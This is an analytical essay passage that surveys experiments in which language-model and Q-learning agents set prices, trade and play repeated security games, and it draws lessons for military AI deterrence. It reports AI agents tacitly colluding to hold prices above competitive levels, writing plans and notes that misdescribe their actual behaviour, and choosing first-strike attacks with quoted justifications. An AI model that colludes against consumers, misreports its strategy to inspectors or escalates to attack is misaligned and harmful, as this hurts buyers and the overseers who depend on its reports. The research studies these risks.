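In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The competitive price was again about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In each round, each copy received its unit cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It did not receive the demand formula or any hint that its rival was a program. It wrote down plans and insights, then set its price. The researchers gave these notes back to it in the next round to serve as its memory.

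The researchers told the model to seek the highest profit in the long run and did not mention collusion or retaliation. They used two versions of the instructions. In one, they also told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and noted that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times, for 300 rounds each time.

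Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. With the undercutting version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and profits were about 55% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With the profitability version, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The difference did not come from new information, since copies with the profitability version consistently answered that undercutting sells more when the researchers asked them.

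At one price an hour, 300 rounds take less than two weeks, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs would have needed almost a century.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI has since superseded as well. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way to the monopoly level. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The profitability version again led to higher prices, but only 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% for the undercutting version, where the average price was below the competitive level. The effect of the wording carried over to DeepSeek-V3.1 better than the high prices did.

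Instructions about the future also have unreliable effects. A designer sets a Q-learning program's discount factor, δ, as a number, but usually tells a language model in words how much to value future profit. Fish and colleagues added a statement to the undercutting version that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory this should weaken restraint, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and the models' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Keppo and colleagues gave blunter instructions to a freely downloadable DeepSeek model. Two sellers told to value the long run settled at about 1.80, while two told to maximise only the current round's profit settled at 1.47. An officer who wrote orders for a military model would in effect be choosing its δ without knowing which phrases change it.

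The format of the information sellers receive also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Models that saw their rival's past prices and set a new price each round could keep prices high. Other models received only a summary of past results every 25 rounds and replied with a probability for each possible price, which a simple program used to draw the actual prices. When two of these sellers faced each other, prices fell towards the competitive level.

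Even the currency unit can affect how language models price. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) multiplied every price and cost by ten, which changes nothing about the game. Six of the seven model set-ups they tested this way then set prices at a different level relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. A military model's restraint might similarly depend on whether its reports give distances in miles or kilometres. A state that knew which model its enemy used could therefore predict little about the model's behaviour without also knowing its instructions and data.

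### Unlike models in one market

Fish and colleagues mostly paired a model with a copy of itself, but opposing armed forces would probably use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in one market and varied which model ran each one. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its maker's cheapest model and ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Newer versions have already replaced some of them.

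With four sellers, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Sellers had a strong incentive to undercut. If three charged the monopoly price, the fourth could cut its price to 1.50 and earn 0.34 a round instead of 0.20, while the others' profits fell to 0.08 each. Lee ran each of 11 mixes of sellers 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the profit gain over the last 50 rounds. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

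| Sellers | Profit gain | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

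The figure for four GPT sellers is negative because, in most of these runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and customers stopped buying. It should not be read as a sign of fierce competition.

A common background can lead copies of the same model to the same opening price without any joint training. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, across 220 cases for each model. This resembles Schelling's puzzles, in which strangers met by choosing whatever stood out. But the two models opened at different prices, and the price that stands out can be a bad one. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00, and each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

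Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Profits were lower in markets with one seller of each model, where half the runs ended near the competitive level. No particular pairing had a statistically significant effect in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, so the effects of individual pairings are uncertain.

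The effect of GPT on stability is much clearer. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. The GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals', and the other models responded, so prices kept changing. If military systems behaved this way, one side's constant minor changes of posture could prevent a stable truce even if neither side was seeking an advantage from them.

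In mixed markets that did settle, the sellers that kept prices high often earned less than those that undercut them. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference was enough to give the DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 87% and the Gemini sellers only 59%. The DeepSeek sellers earned more in 14 of the 20 runs, and the Gemini sellers in one.

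The gap lasted because the Gemini sellers mostly stopped retaliating. In the first 30 rounds, they cut their price about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. After that, they did so only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. DeepSeek sellers retaliated more often, 31% of the time, and earned more than each model they faced in two-model markets.

Still, the Gemini sellers were far better off than they would have been under competition, and a price war to recover the missing share might have cost them more than they regained. States face the same choice when a rival uses what strategists call salami tactics, taking a little at a time. Each gain is too small to fight over, so the restrained side keeps losing ground. A military system that learned to avoid escalation could be vulnerable to an opponent that learned how much it could take without provoking a response.

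Other experiments found similar patterns. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profitability version and the other the undercutting version, the first charged more but earned less. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one model held a high price while another learned how far below it to stay. When Keppo and colleagues paired a seller told to value the long run with one told to maximise current profit, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.62. In a typical run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60.

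Differences in ability did less harm. A larger and a smaller version of the DeepSeek model reached 1.78, almost as high as two copies of the larger one, although the mixed pair took 458 rounds instead of 195. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. But when Keppo and colleagues paired the larger model with a frozen Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended near the competitive level. The model's plans described stable prices as a way to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program treated them as just another entry in its table.

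Language models may also carry habits from one opponent to the next. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that, in a joint task outside markets, collusive habits can persist in an agent's memory after it gets a new partner. A state would want this when its restrained system first meets another restrained system. But if the new opponent is aggressive, the same habit leaves the system open to attack until it adapts.

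Shared background knowledge may therefore partly substitute for the joint training of Q-learning programs, but it produces restraint more readily than it produces retaliation against a side that attacks. Two systems could both have learned from their training data that war is ruinous, and one could still find that the other does not respond to small attacks.

### Does a plan to retaliate mean that the model would?

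Unlike a table of prices, a language model's plans are in plain words, but they may not be a reliable record of its strategy. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from their GPT-4 sellers' plans. Only 239, about one in 370, mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from the profitability version, which also had the higher prices.

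To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 0.04, compared with a monopoly markup of about 0.93. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. Both tests also deleted the seller's other notes, so the deletion alone cannot explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other.

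The content of the plans therefore had a small but real effect. But a sentence about avoiding a price war concerns what the rival might do, so it is evidence only that the expectation of retaliation can deter the model. Deterrence also requires that the model would retaliate if its rival cut prices, and the sentence is not evidence of that.

Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in the price records. With the profitability version, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's tended to be about 1 cent lower in the next round. With the undercutting version, the figure was 0.2 cents. They considered this consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu calculated that even a seller in this market that cared only about the current round's profit would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price about 3 or 4 cents, because a cheaper rival makes a lower price more profitable.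 A model they instructed to ignore future profit produced the same kind of correlation.

Tran and Yu tested directly for retaliation by forcing price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues had. For each cut, they copied a running market, lowered one seller's price in the copy, and compared the rival's next price there with its price in the original. Both versions used the same random numbers as far as the software allowed.

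Of the nine models tested as sellers without extra training, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched only about 37% of it. GPT-5.2 also mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. The freely downloadable models did so in up to 16% of theirs but did not retaliate. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, so its willingness to retaliate did not guarantee much restraint in price competition.

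The models' notes could also misdescribe what was already happening. Lee found that DeepSeek sellers wrote of tacit collusion both when prices had settled well above the competitive level and when they had settled close to it. The Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 described their ruinous price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An inspector who read only these notes would have concluded that the sellers were successfully restraining themselves in all three cases.

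An explicit order to retaliate worked better than a model's own remarks about retaliation. Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, to hold the monopoly price and answer any substantial cut with one round at the competitive price. The model did so, and cutting the price was no longer profitable. Without the instruction, the same model barely responded to cuts. This suggests that designers can give a language model an effective threat, at least when the rule is simple and carrying it out sacrifices little profit.

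Training a model to discover for itself how to threaten rivals proved harder. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high, so it could be deterred. But when they paired it with a copy of itself, neither copy responded to a 10% price cut, so cutting was profitable and neither deterred the other.

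They then trained the same model against a cheater that undercut the monopoly price in about half of all rounds. A price war would have cost the model some profit, but it would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds and recovered the loss. The model did not learn to start one in any of nine training runs, because each run included only 5 to 23 price wars in about 40,000 replies to a cheat. Instead, it usually learned to match the cuts. Pairs of copies from four of the nine runs could then enforce high prices against a 10% cut, though cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

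When the researchers forced a price war in one reply out of ten, the model learned to wage one itself. But in three of four runs, it mostly did so only in situations like those where they had forced it, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. At the higher price where its copies settled, it no longer punished a cut with a price war.

A military deterrent threatens retaliation that would also hurt the side carrying it out. A state could train its system against a simulated enemy that punishes every attack, and the system would learn not to attack. If its real enemy trained its own system the same way, neither system would attack, and each would look like a successful deterrent even though it might not retaliate if attacked. To teach the system to retaliate, its designers would have to make the simulated enemy attack and have the system practise retaliating even when that hurt its own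 side. They would also have to vary the attacks, or the system might retaliate only against the ones it had practised on.

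## Restraint when actions are hard to see and moves are fast

Most of the pricing programs described so far could observe exactly what their rivals had just charged. Armed forces seldom know so precisely what a rival has done. A radar that goes blank may be jammed or broken, and a network intrusion may come from the rival, criminals or a third country posing as the rival. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines what learning programs do when noise hides their rivals' actions.

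The programs trade in a simulated financial market. In each round, two programs learn the true value of a new asset, choose how much to buy or sell, and then see the market price. The price also depends on noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Neither program sees the other's order.

Restraint here means placing smaller orders. Suppose an asset that is worth 1 on average is worth 2 this round, and each unit ordered raises the price by 0.002, roughly as in the main version of the market. If both traders buy 125 units, the price rises to 1.50 and each earns 62.5. If one buys 187.5 instead, the price rises to 1.625, and that trader earns 70 and the other earns 47. If both pursue their own profit, each buys about 167 and earns 56. The traders therefore face the same dilemma as the two shops.

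The trader who bought 125 units expected a price of 1.50 and sees 1.625, a gap of 0.125. Dou and colleagues ran a quiet market, in which random orders typically moved the price by about 0.0002, and a noisy one, in which they moved it by about 0.2. Only a larger order from the rival could explain the gap in the quiet market, but in the noisy market the gap is smaller than an ordinary random fluctuation.

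### Two routes to the same restraint

The traders used Q-learning, and in the quiet market their profit gain was about 75%. Competition reduces profits less here than between the shops, so the traders earned only about 10% more than they would have under competition. When the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order for a single round, both traded aggressively in the next round and earned less. When the researchers hid the last round's price from the traders, the profit gain fell to zero. This is good evidence that the restraint depended on watching the price and reacting to it.

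They checked only that neither trader could do better by slightly changing its strategy. This was a less demanding test than the search for a best plan that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran on the pricing programs.

In the noisy market, the profit gain was also substantial, but the forced deviation brought no response. The traders held back because they had learned to undervalue large orders. Suppose random orders add 200 units of buying in the example above. Two traders who each bought 167 units now lose 11 apiece, while two who each bought 125 still earn 12.5. After a bad enough loss, a program gives the large order a low value and stops trying it, so the estimate stays low. The effect of a lucky profit doesn't last, because the program repeats the order and later results correct the estimate. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, and they label the two routes "artificial intelligence"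 and "artificial stupidity".

As noise increased from a low level, the profit gain first fell, because the price became a less reliable sign of what the rival had done. Then it rose again as over-pruning became the main cause of the gain. Greater patience raised profits in the low-noise market but made little difference in the high-noise one, where no trader was weighing future retaliation.

The first route required both low noise and many investors who trade without regard to news about the asset's value. Without these investors, the dealer who sets the price tries to infer the asset's value from the total of all orders. The informed traders then keep their orders small enough to blend in with the random ones, so the price reveals little about either trader's behaviour, however small the noise. Armed forces conceal their movements for similar reasons. Concealment that protects an operation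 may also obscure the signs that mutual restraint depends on.

Only the quiet-market route to restraint resembles deterrence. In the noisy market, the traders hold back without threats, as the algorithms did in the simpler pricing markets. All the simulated traders also ran the same algorithm, a condition Dou and colleagues called "instrumental, though not necessary" in a March 2025 draft. They added that a better algorithm on one side could disrupt the restraint that rests on bias, as an upgrade did in Asker and colleagues' market.

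Programs that coordinate will not necessarily coordinate on restraint. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes later work by Dou in which traders that plan ahead may buy aggressively together to create a bubble, then sell together at the expense of other investors.

### Punishing a rival that did nothing

Dou and colleagues also disturbed the quiet market with an extra random order. Although neither trader had deviated, both began trading aggressively, usually for about two rounds, when the extra order was at least 2.5% of a trader's typical order. An extra order a tenth of that size brought no response. Rounding may explain part of this difference, because the programs could distinguish only 31 price levels.

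The theory requires these mistaken punishments. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly produced more, or just that demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed number of rounds before returning to restraint.

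If the trigger and the length of the price war are well chosen, no firm gains by cheating, so none cheats. Every firm can then work out that weak demand caused a low price, but they must fight the price war anyway. If they forgave a low price whenever they believed their rivals innocent, they would forgive every time, and cheating would go unpunished.

The condition for restraint needs two more probabilities. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a round when both players hold back, and d the chance of an alarm when one of them deviates. Let L be the discounted loss to a player when a punishment begins. Deviating gains D − C now and raises the chance of punishment by d − f, so restraint requires

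δ(d − f)L ≥ D − C.

Suppose the two shops have a δ of 0.95, a false alarm in 5% of peaceful rounds and a 50% chance of noticing a price cut. The gain from undercutting is 2. With a price war of two rounds, L is about 3.6 and the left side is about 1.5, which is less than the gain. With three rounds, L is about 5.0 and the left side is about 2.1, which is enough to deter undercutting. Even if neither shop ever cheats, a false alarm starts a price war after 20 peaceful rounds on average. The shops therefore spend 3 of every 23 rounds in a price war, and their average profit is 2.74 instead of 3.

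The two sides could replace the price war with one round of the ruinous war from the start of the report, which gives each side −20. This threat deters easily, but with false alarms in 5% of rounds the average payoff drops to 1.9. At 10% it drops to 0.9, slightly less than the 1 a round that the two sides would get from undercutting each other forever, even if both always held back when the rules required it.

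Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, put Q-learning programs in a market adapted from Green and Porter's. They report that, given enough time to learn, the programs colluded, and low prices set off price wars that were harsh at first and then faded. The wars followed both deviations and falls in demand. Together with the quiet trading market, this shows that learning programs can discover a threat that works under noise, although it is sometimes carried out when no one has deviated.

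For armed forces, a false alarm means retaliating for an attack that did not happen. Suppose a rival's patrol drone loses its navigation signal and crosses a disputed line. The other side's analysts are fairly sure it was an accident, but if accidents never have consequences, the rival can disguise deliberate probes as accidents. Green and Porter's logic therefore calls for some punishment, such as three days of jamming. But a government would find it hard to justify harming people over an event it believes was innocent, and if the only available punishment is a nuclear strike, no rate of false alarms is acceptable.

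The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they agree on when a price war has started and when it should end. Opposing militaries lack this shared signal because they read different sensors. One may respond to an incident with three days of jamming as limited retaliation, while the other, having noticed no incident, takes the jamming for an unprovoked attack and retaliates. A rule that works when both sides see the same signal could then produce a long exchange that neither side's rule called for.

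### Fast moves in plain sight

Automation shortens the time between a move and the response. If people discount the future at a rate r per year and a round lasts t years, the discount factor is

δ = e^(−rt).

At a discount rate of r = 5% a year, the discount factor δ is 0.951 for yearly rounds and about 0.999994 for hourly ones. When each side sees the other's moves perfectly, shorter rounds make restraint much easier. Suppose that permanent punishment would reduce an attacker's payoff by 2 a year. That loss has a present value of about 40, so attacking is worthwhile only if it gains more than this before the response arrives. The attacker would have to gain at a rate of slightly more than 39 a year if the response takes a year, and about 350,000 a year if it takes an hour.

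The German petrol stations were close to this case, since their prices became public within minutes. But the argument depends on the gain building up over time, as it does when an intruder copies files or a patrol occupies ground. An attacker who destroys an airfield with a missile gains everything at once, so a quick response cannot reduce the gain.

### Fast moves through noise

A short round also leaves less time to gather evidence. Suppose a state keeps an index of hostile activity on its networks. On quiet days the index averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. On days when the rival is probing, it averages 2. If the state checks once a day and treats any reading above 2 as an attack, it raises a false alarm on 2.3% of quiet days and detects the rival on half of the days when the rival is probing.

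Now suppose a machine makes the same judgment 100 times a day, about once every 14 minutes, using only the evidence from that interval. Each interval contains a hundredth of the rival's daily activity but a tenth of the daily random variation, because random errors partly cancel over longer periods. The machine needs a much stricter threshold each time to keep the same daily rate of false alarms. Even if the rival probes all day, the machine then has less than a 5% chance of detecting it.

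Probing for a single interval gains a hundredth as much as probing all day, but it raises the chance of an alarm by less than a hundredth as much, from about 0.023% to 0.047%. To deter it, the punishment would have to be about 19 times as harsh as with daily checks. If the machine lowered its alarm threshold instead, it would retaliate by mistake far more often. A detector that checks every second will raise about 32 false alarms a year even if it errs only once in a million checks.

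The machine could add up its evidence and decide only at the end of the day. This works if the rival cannot follow the running total. A rival that knows at noon that the total is far below the threshold for an alarm can probe all afternoon with little risk. If it knows that the total is almost certain to cross the threshold, it has little left to lose by probing.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates the effects of patience and speed by comparing a lower interest rate, shorter periods in which players cannot change their actions, and faster reporting of accumulated information. If players see each other's actions perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If they see them imperfectly, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but shorter periods and faster reports make it harder when the interest rate is already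 small. The formula for δ does not show this difference, because r and t enter it only as a product, so halving either has the same effect on δ.

Dou and colleagues found that patience raised profits in the quiet market, but this is not evidence that faster trading would do the same. They varied the discount factor while keeping the noise in each round the same, which is like changing the interest rate rather than the length of the rounds.

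Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved a stronger result in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. Two firms cannot collude at all if they sell identical goods, compete by choosing quantities, and can respond quickly to noisy information that arrives continuously, without sudden events. This holds even if the firms can pay each other or play different roles. Sannikov and Skrzypacz attribute the result to the firms' ability to respond quickly to new information, which unravels any collusive scheme.

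The assumption about sudden events matters most for the military comparison. Suppose explosions at a border post happen by accident once every 1,000 days, but once every two days if the rival is attacking. An explosion is then about 500 times as likely under attack, whether the period is a day or a minute, so shorter rounds do not weaken this kind of evidence. Restraint when moves are fast is therefore more plausible for shelling than for network probes, electronic interference or a slow build-up of troops, whose signs accumulate gradually among ordinary fluctuations. The proof covers firms that choose quantities, and nobody appears to have extended it to a model of military rivalry.

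Some experimental evidence supports the effect of noise. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated market game with noisy prices and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. In theory, faster reactions should help collusion up to a point and then hurt it. In the experiment, the usual advantage of reacting quickly disappeared under noise.

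If the results carry over, military systems should defend quickly but retaliate slowly. Blocking an intruder within milliseconds requires no proof that the intrusion was deliberate, and a mistaken block does little damage. Retaliation can wait until the evidence has accumulated. Delaying retaliation, however, conflicts with the main reason for automating, which is to act faster than the enemy.

Requiring a human to approve each response might not provide a useful delay. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that commanders with only minutes to respond may depend entirely on the machine's judgment, since they would have no time to verify what the enemy is doing. It proposes a military version of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast. A treaty would require all sides' systems to pause or scale back offensive action once a measure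 of escalation rose too quickly. But no central authority could impose a pause on all sides in a war as an exchange does on traders, and an aggressor might achieve its aims without escalating fast enough to trigger one.

### Who launched the attack?

When there are only two rivals, the only doubt is whether an attack took place, but when there are several, the victim may know that it has been attacked without knowing by whom. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky imagine that someone has stolen the plans for a new fighter jet from an American defence contractor's computers. The intrusion seems to come from China, but other countries could easily have made it look that way. Titan Rain is a real example. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, experts suspected the Chinese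 government of these intrusions, but rogue Chinese civilians or another country could have been responsible.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, sees noisy evidence of who attacked, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. In the model, the attackers' incentives are linked even if the attackers have nothing to do with each other.

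Suppose country A attacks six times a year and country B twice. The evidence points to A after 80% of A's attacks and 30% of B's, and otherwise it points to B. Among the cases that point to B, an average of 1.2 a year are A's attacks and 1.4 are B's, so B is guilty in 54% of them. If A doubles its attacks, 2.4 of these cases are A's, and the chance that B is guilty falls to 37%. A defender who retaliates only when guilt is more likely than not will stop retaliating against B. A's increased aggression has made B safer, so B can now attack more often too.

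Focusing on the usual suspects has the same effect. Wolitzky told MIT News that North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity if the first instinct after every cyberattack is to retaliate against Russia and China.

Better information does not always strengthen deterrence in this model. Baliga and colleagues found that deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it detects more attacks and the attackers remain as easy to identify. Deterrence also improves when the defender misses an attack that it would have blamed on the wrong country, because a country that suffers retaliation for other countries' attacks gains less by holding back. Wrongful blame raises f and so shrinks d − f in the condition for restraint.

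Other improvements can backfire, such as detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify. If new sensors pick up many intrusions by B that resemble A's work, the defender becomes less sure that A is guilty even when it is, and may stop retaliating.

Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the defender retaliates only when it is at least 80% sure who is guilty, and one kind of evidence makes it 85% sure that A is, so it always retaliates in those cases. A new forensic tool then divides them into two equal groups, one in which the defender is 95% sure and one in which it is 75% sure. The defender no longer retaliates in the second group, so the share of guilty cases in which A faces retaliation falls from 100% to 56%. The defender punishes fewer innocent countries, but A has less reason to hold back.

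A defender that could commit in advance would do better, because it could promise to retaliate in some doubtful cases that it would later prefer to let pass. But Baliga, Wolitzky and their co-author also found that the defender should not always commit to more retaliation after every signal. If some evidence is equally likely whether or not an adversary attacked, retaliating because of that evidence gives the adversary no reason to refrain. They advised the United States to retaliate aggressively when the source of an attack is clear and to hold back when it is not.

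The defender's strength may also be uncertain. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) modelled a defender that cannot be sure who attacked but can send noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. These signals deter the attacker in some equilibria.

Automating retaliation would provide the commitment that Baliga and colleagues recommend, but it would also make forging evidence more rewarding. A third country that discovered which evidence triggers retaliation could plant that evidence and start a conflict between two rivals that were both holding back.

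## A repeated security game in which striking first can pay

A seller that loses customers to a price cut can usually respond the next day, but an armed attack may destroy the victim's ability to respond. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game that ends as soon as any player attacks.

For comparison, the earlier *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as in the two shops' table. The models played mostly against fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and knew the chance that the match would end after each round. Chances of 10%, 25% and 75% correspond to a δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Restraint needs a δ of at least 0.5, so theory allows it in the first two cases and rules it out in the third.

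Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly followed the theory, cooperating in 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96%. Both models had the same information about the future, but only Gemini used it. Successful strategies gained copies as each tournament went on, and in the 75% case GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of five phases. In these games, though, a betrayed player could retaliate as long as the match continued.

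### An attack that ends the game

In Chupilkin's basic game, two players choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. If both do nothing, they play another round. If either attacks, the game ends. The outcomes for a player, from best to worst, follow the same order as the shops' profits: attacking a rival that does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacks. The instructions gave no numerical values for these outcomes. Every game lasted at most ten rounds, though in the basic version the players knew only that the number of rounds was unknown.

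The players were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, each facing copies of itself. Each model played 20 games of each of the four versions, making 320 games across all models. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack. The rates for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| | Basic game | Three players | Players know there are ten rounds | Players can send messages |
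|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The overall rate of 65% depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Without Sonnet it would be 87%.

Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 51 began in the first round, before the players had any history to react to. One player attacked alone in 25 of the wars, and both attacked in 27. This is almost exactly the split expected if each copy of a model chose independently, so the one-sided wars need no separate explanation.

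The peaceful games are not evidence of deterrence by retaliation, because the victim of an attack never got another move. An attacker risked only the loss of future peace, and the instructions did not say whether that was worth anything. If the four outcomes are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0, ten peaceful rounds bring 30 and attacking at once brings at most 5. If they are worth 1, −1, −2 and −3, because even a peaceful standoff is costly, the best plan is to attack at once and end the game. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking, so the models that attacked immediately were not clearly making a mistake.

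### The reasons the models gave

Each player wrote a private explanation along with its choice. In one game, GPT-5 argued that it was guaranteed to avoid the worst outcome if it attacked, and called attacking the "maximin, risk-dominant choice". Sonnet treated the unknown length of the game as a reason to test whether the other side would cooperate. In later rounds, it described an attack as giving up a stream of good outcomes for a single better one.

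Chupilkin sorted the models' explanations by their main argument. In the basic game, 51% were about cooperating when the end is unknown and 28% were about precaution or striking first. These shares make the models look more peaceful than they were, because a ten-round game produces 20 explanations and a war in the first round produces only two. Sonnet's 20 peaceful games therefore supplied about 60% of all explanations in the basic game.

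Comparisons between versions of the game have the same weakness, but one difference is too large to dismiss. Reasoning backwards from the last round made up 27% of explanations when the players knew there were ten rounds, compared with 1% in the basic game. These explanations record the considerations a model put into words just before choosing, and Chupilkin warns against treating them as a direct view of why it acted.

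### A known end and a third player

When the number of rounds was known, war broke out in all 80 games, including all 20 of Sonnet's. Only one of these wars began at the end, in round 10, when it would have been safe to cheat, and 60 began in round 1. Gemini, for example, worked back from the last round and concluded that attacking at once was the only rational strategy.

That textbook argument does not quite fit this game. Both players would attack in round 10, but a player that attacks in round 9 never reaches round 10. If a mutual attack counts as a loss, the player gains by avoiding it, and the argument holds. Suppose instead that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5, mutual peace 4, a mutual attack 2 and being attacked while peaceful 0. Staying peaceful in round 9 and fighting in round 10 then brings 4 + 2 = 6, while attacking in round 9 brings 5, so nine rounds of peace could be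 an equilibrium. The instructions did not specify which case applied, and all four models ended up at war anyway.

A military system could face a known end date if, for example, a ceasefire has an expiry date or designers score the system on a mission of exactly 30 days. If the result carries over, a fixed date could undermine restraint long before it arrives, even if the two countries expect to remain rivals after it. A random end would be safer, since Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in most of its moves when each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round.

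Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 7 to 26. Part of this increase arises simply because there is one more player who might attack. GPT-5 Mini's war rate of 75% in the basic game implies that each copy attacked about half the time. Three copies attacking at the same rate would start a war in 87.5% of games, and the actual figure was 95%. The same calculation for all four models gives an average of 71%, so the extra player alone explains about 6 of the 16 points. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which never attacked against one rival but went to war in 6 of 20 games against two.

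Schelling's idea that rivals converge on whatever stands out can apply to attacks as well as limits. In a three-player game, Sonnet described round 10 as a "natural focal point" for everyone to attack, although it had not been told that the game would end there. Two of the three-player wars did begin in that round.

### Messages that arrived too late to matter

When players could send each other public messages, the war rate fell from 65% to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this to signalling, reciprocity and informal rules, but the timing of the wars suggests a different explanation.

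Players received each other's messages only in the following round, so none had read one before making its first choice. Yet first-round wars fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them, which accounts for the whole decline in wars. Peace that survived the first round later broke down in only one of 29 games without messages and one of 47 with them, so reading messages could do little to prevent further wars. Knowing that it could communicate, or reading instructions that mentioned communication, seems to have made a model less likely to attack.

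The effect came almost entirely from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. Sonnet was already peaceful, and GPT-5's rate fell only from 95% to 90%. Yet GPT-5 made the most elaborate proposals. In one game, it proposed that a player wishing to end the peace announce its attack a round in advance. A player that kept this promise would get its third-best outcome instead of its best, so a selfish player would have good reason to break it. GPT-5 argued openly for attacking in nearly half of its messages.

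The pricing programs had no way to talk, so the basic game, with its 65% war rate, is the closer comparison.

### When an attack can remove the punisher

The shops can always respond to a price cut, and the victims in Chupilkin's game never can. Most real attacks lie somewhere between. Let q now be the chance that a first strike disarms the victim, and W the attacker's payoff in every later round if it does. If the strike fails to disarm, the attacker gets the punishment payoff P, as before. The condition for restraint between the shops then becomes

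C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δ[qW + (1 − q)P]/(1 − δ).

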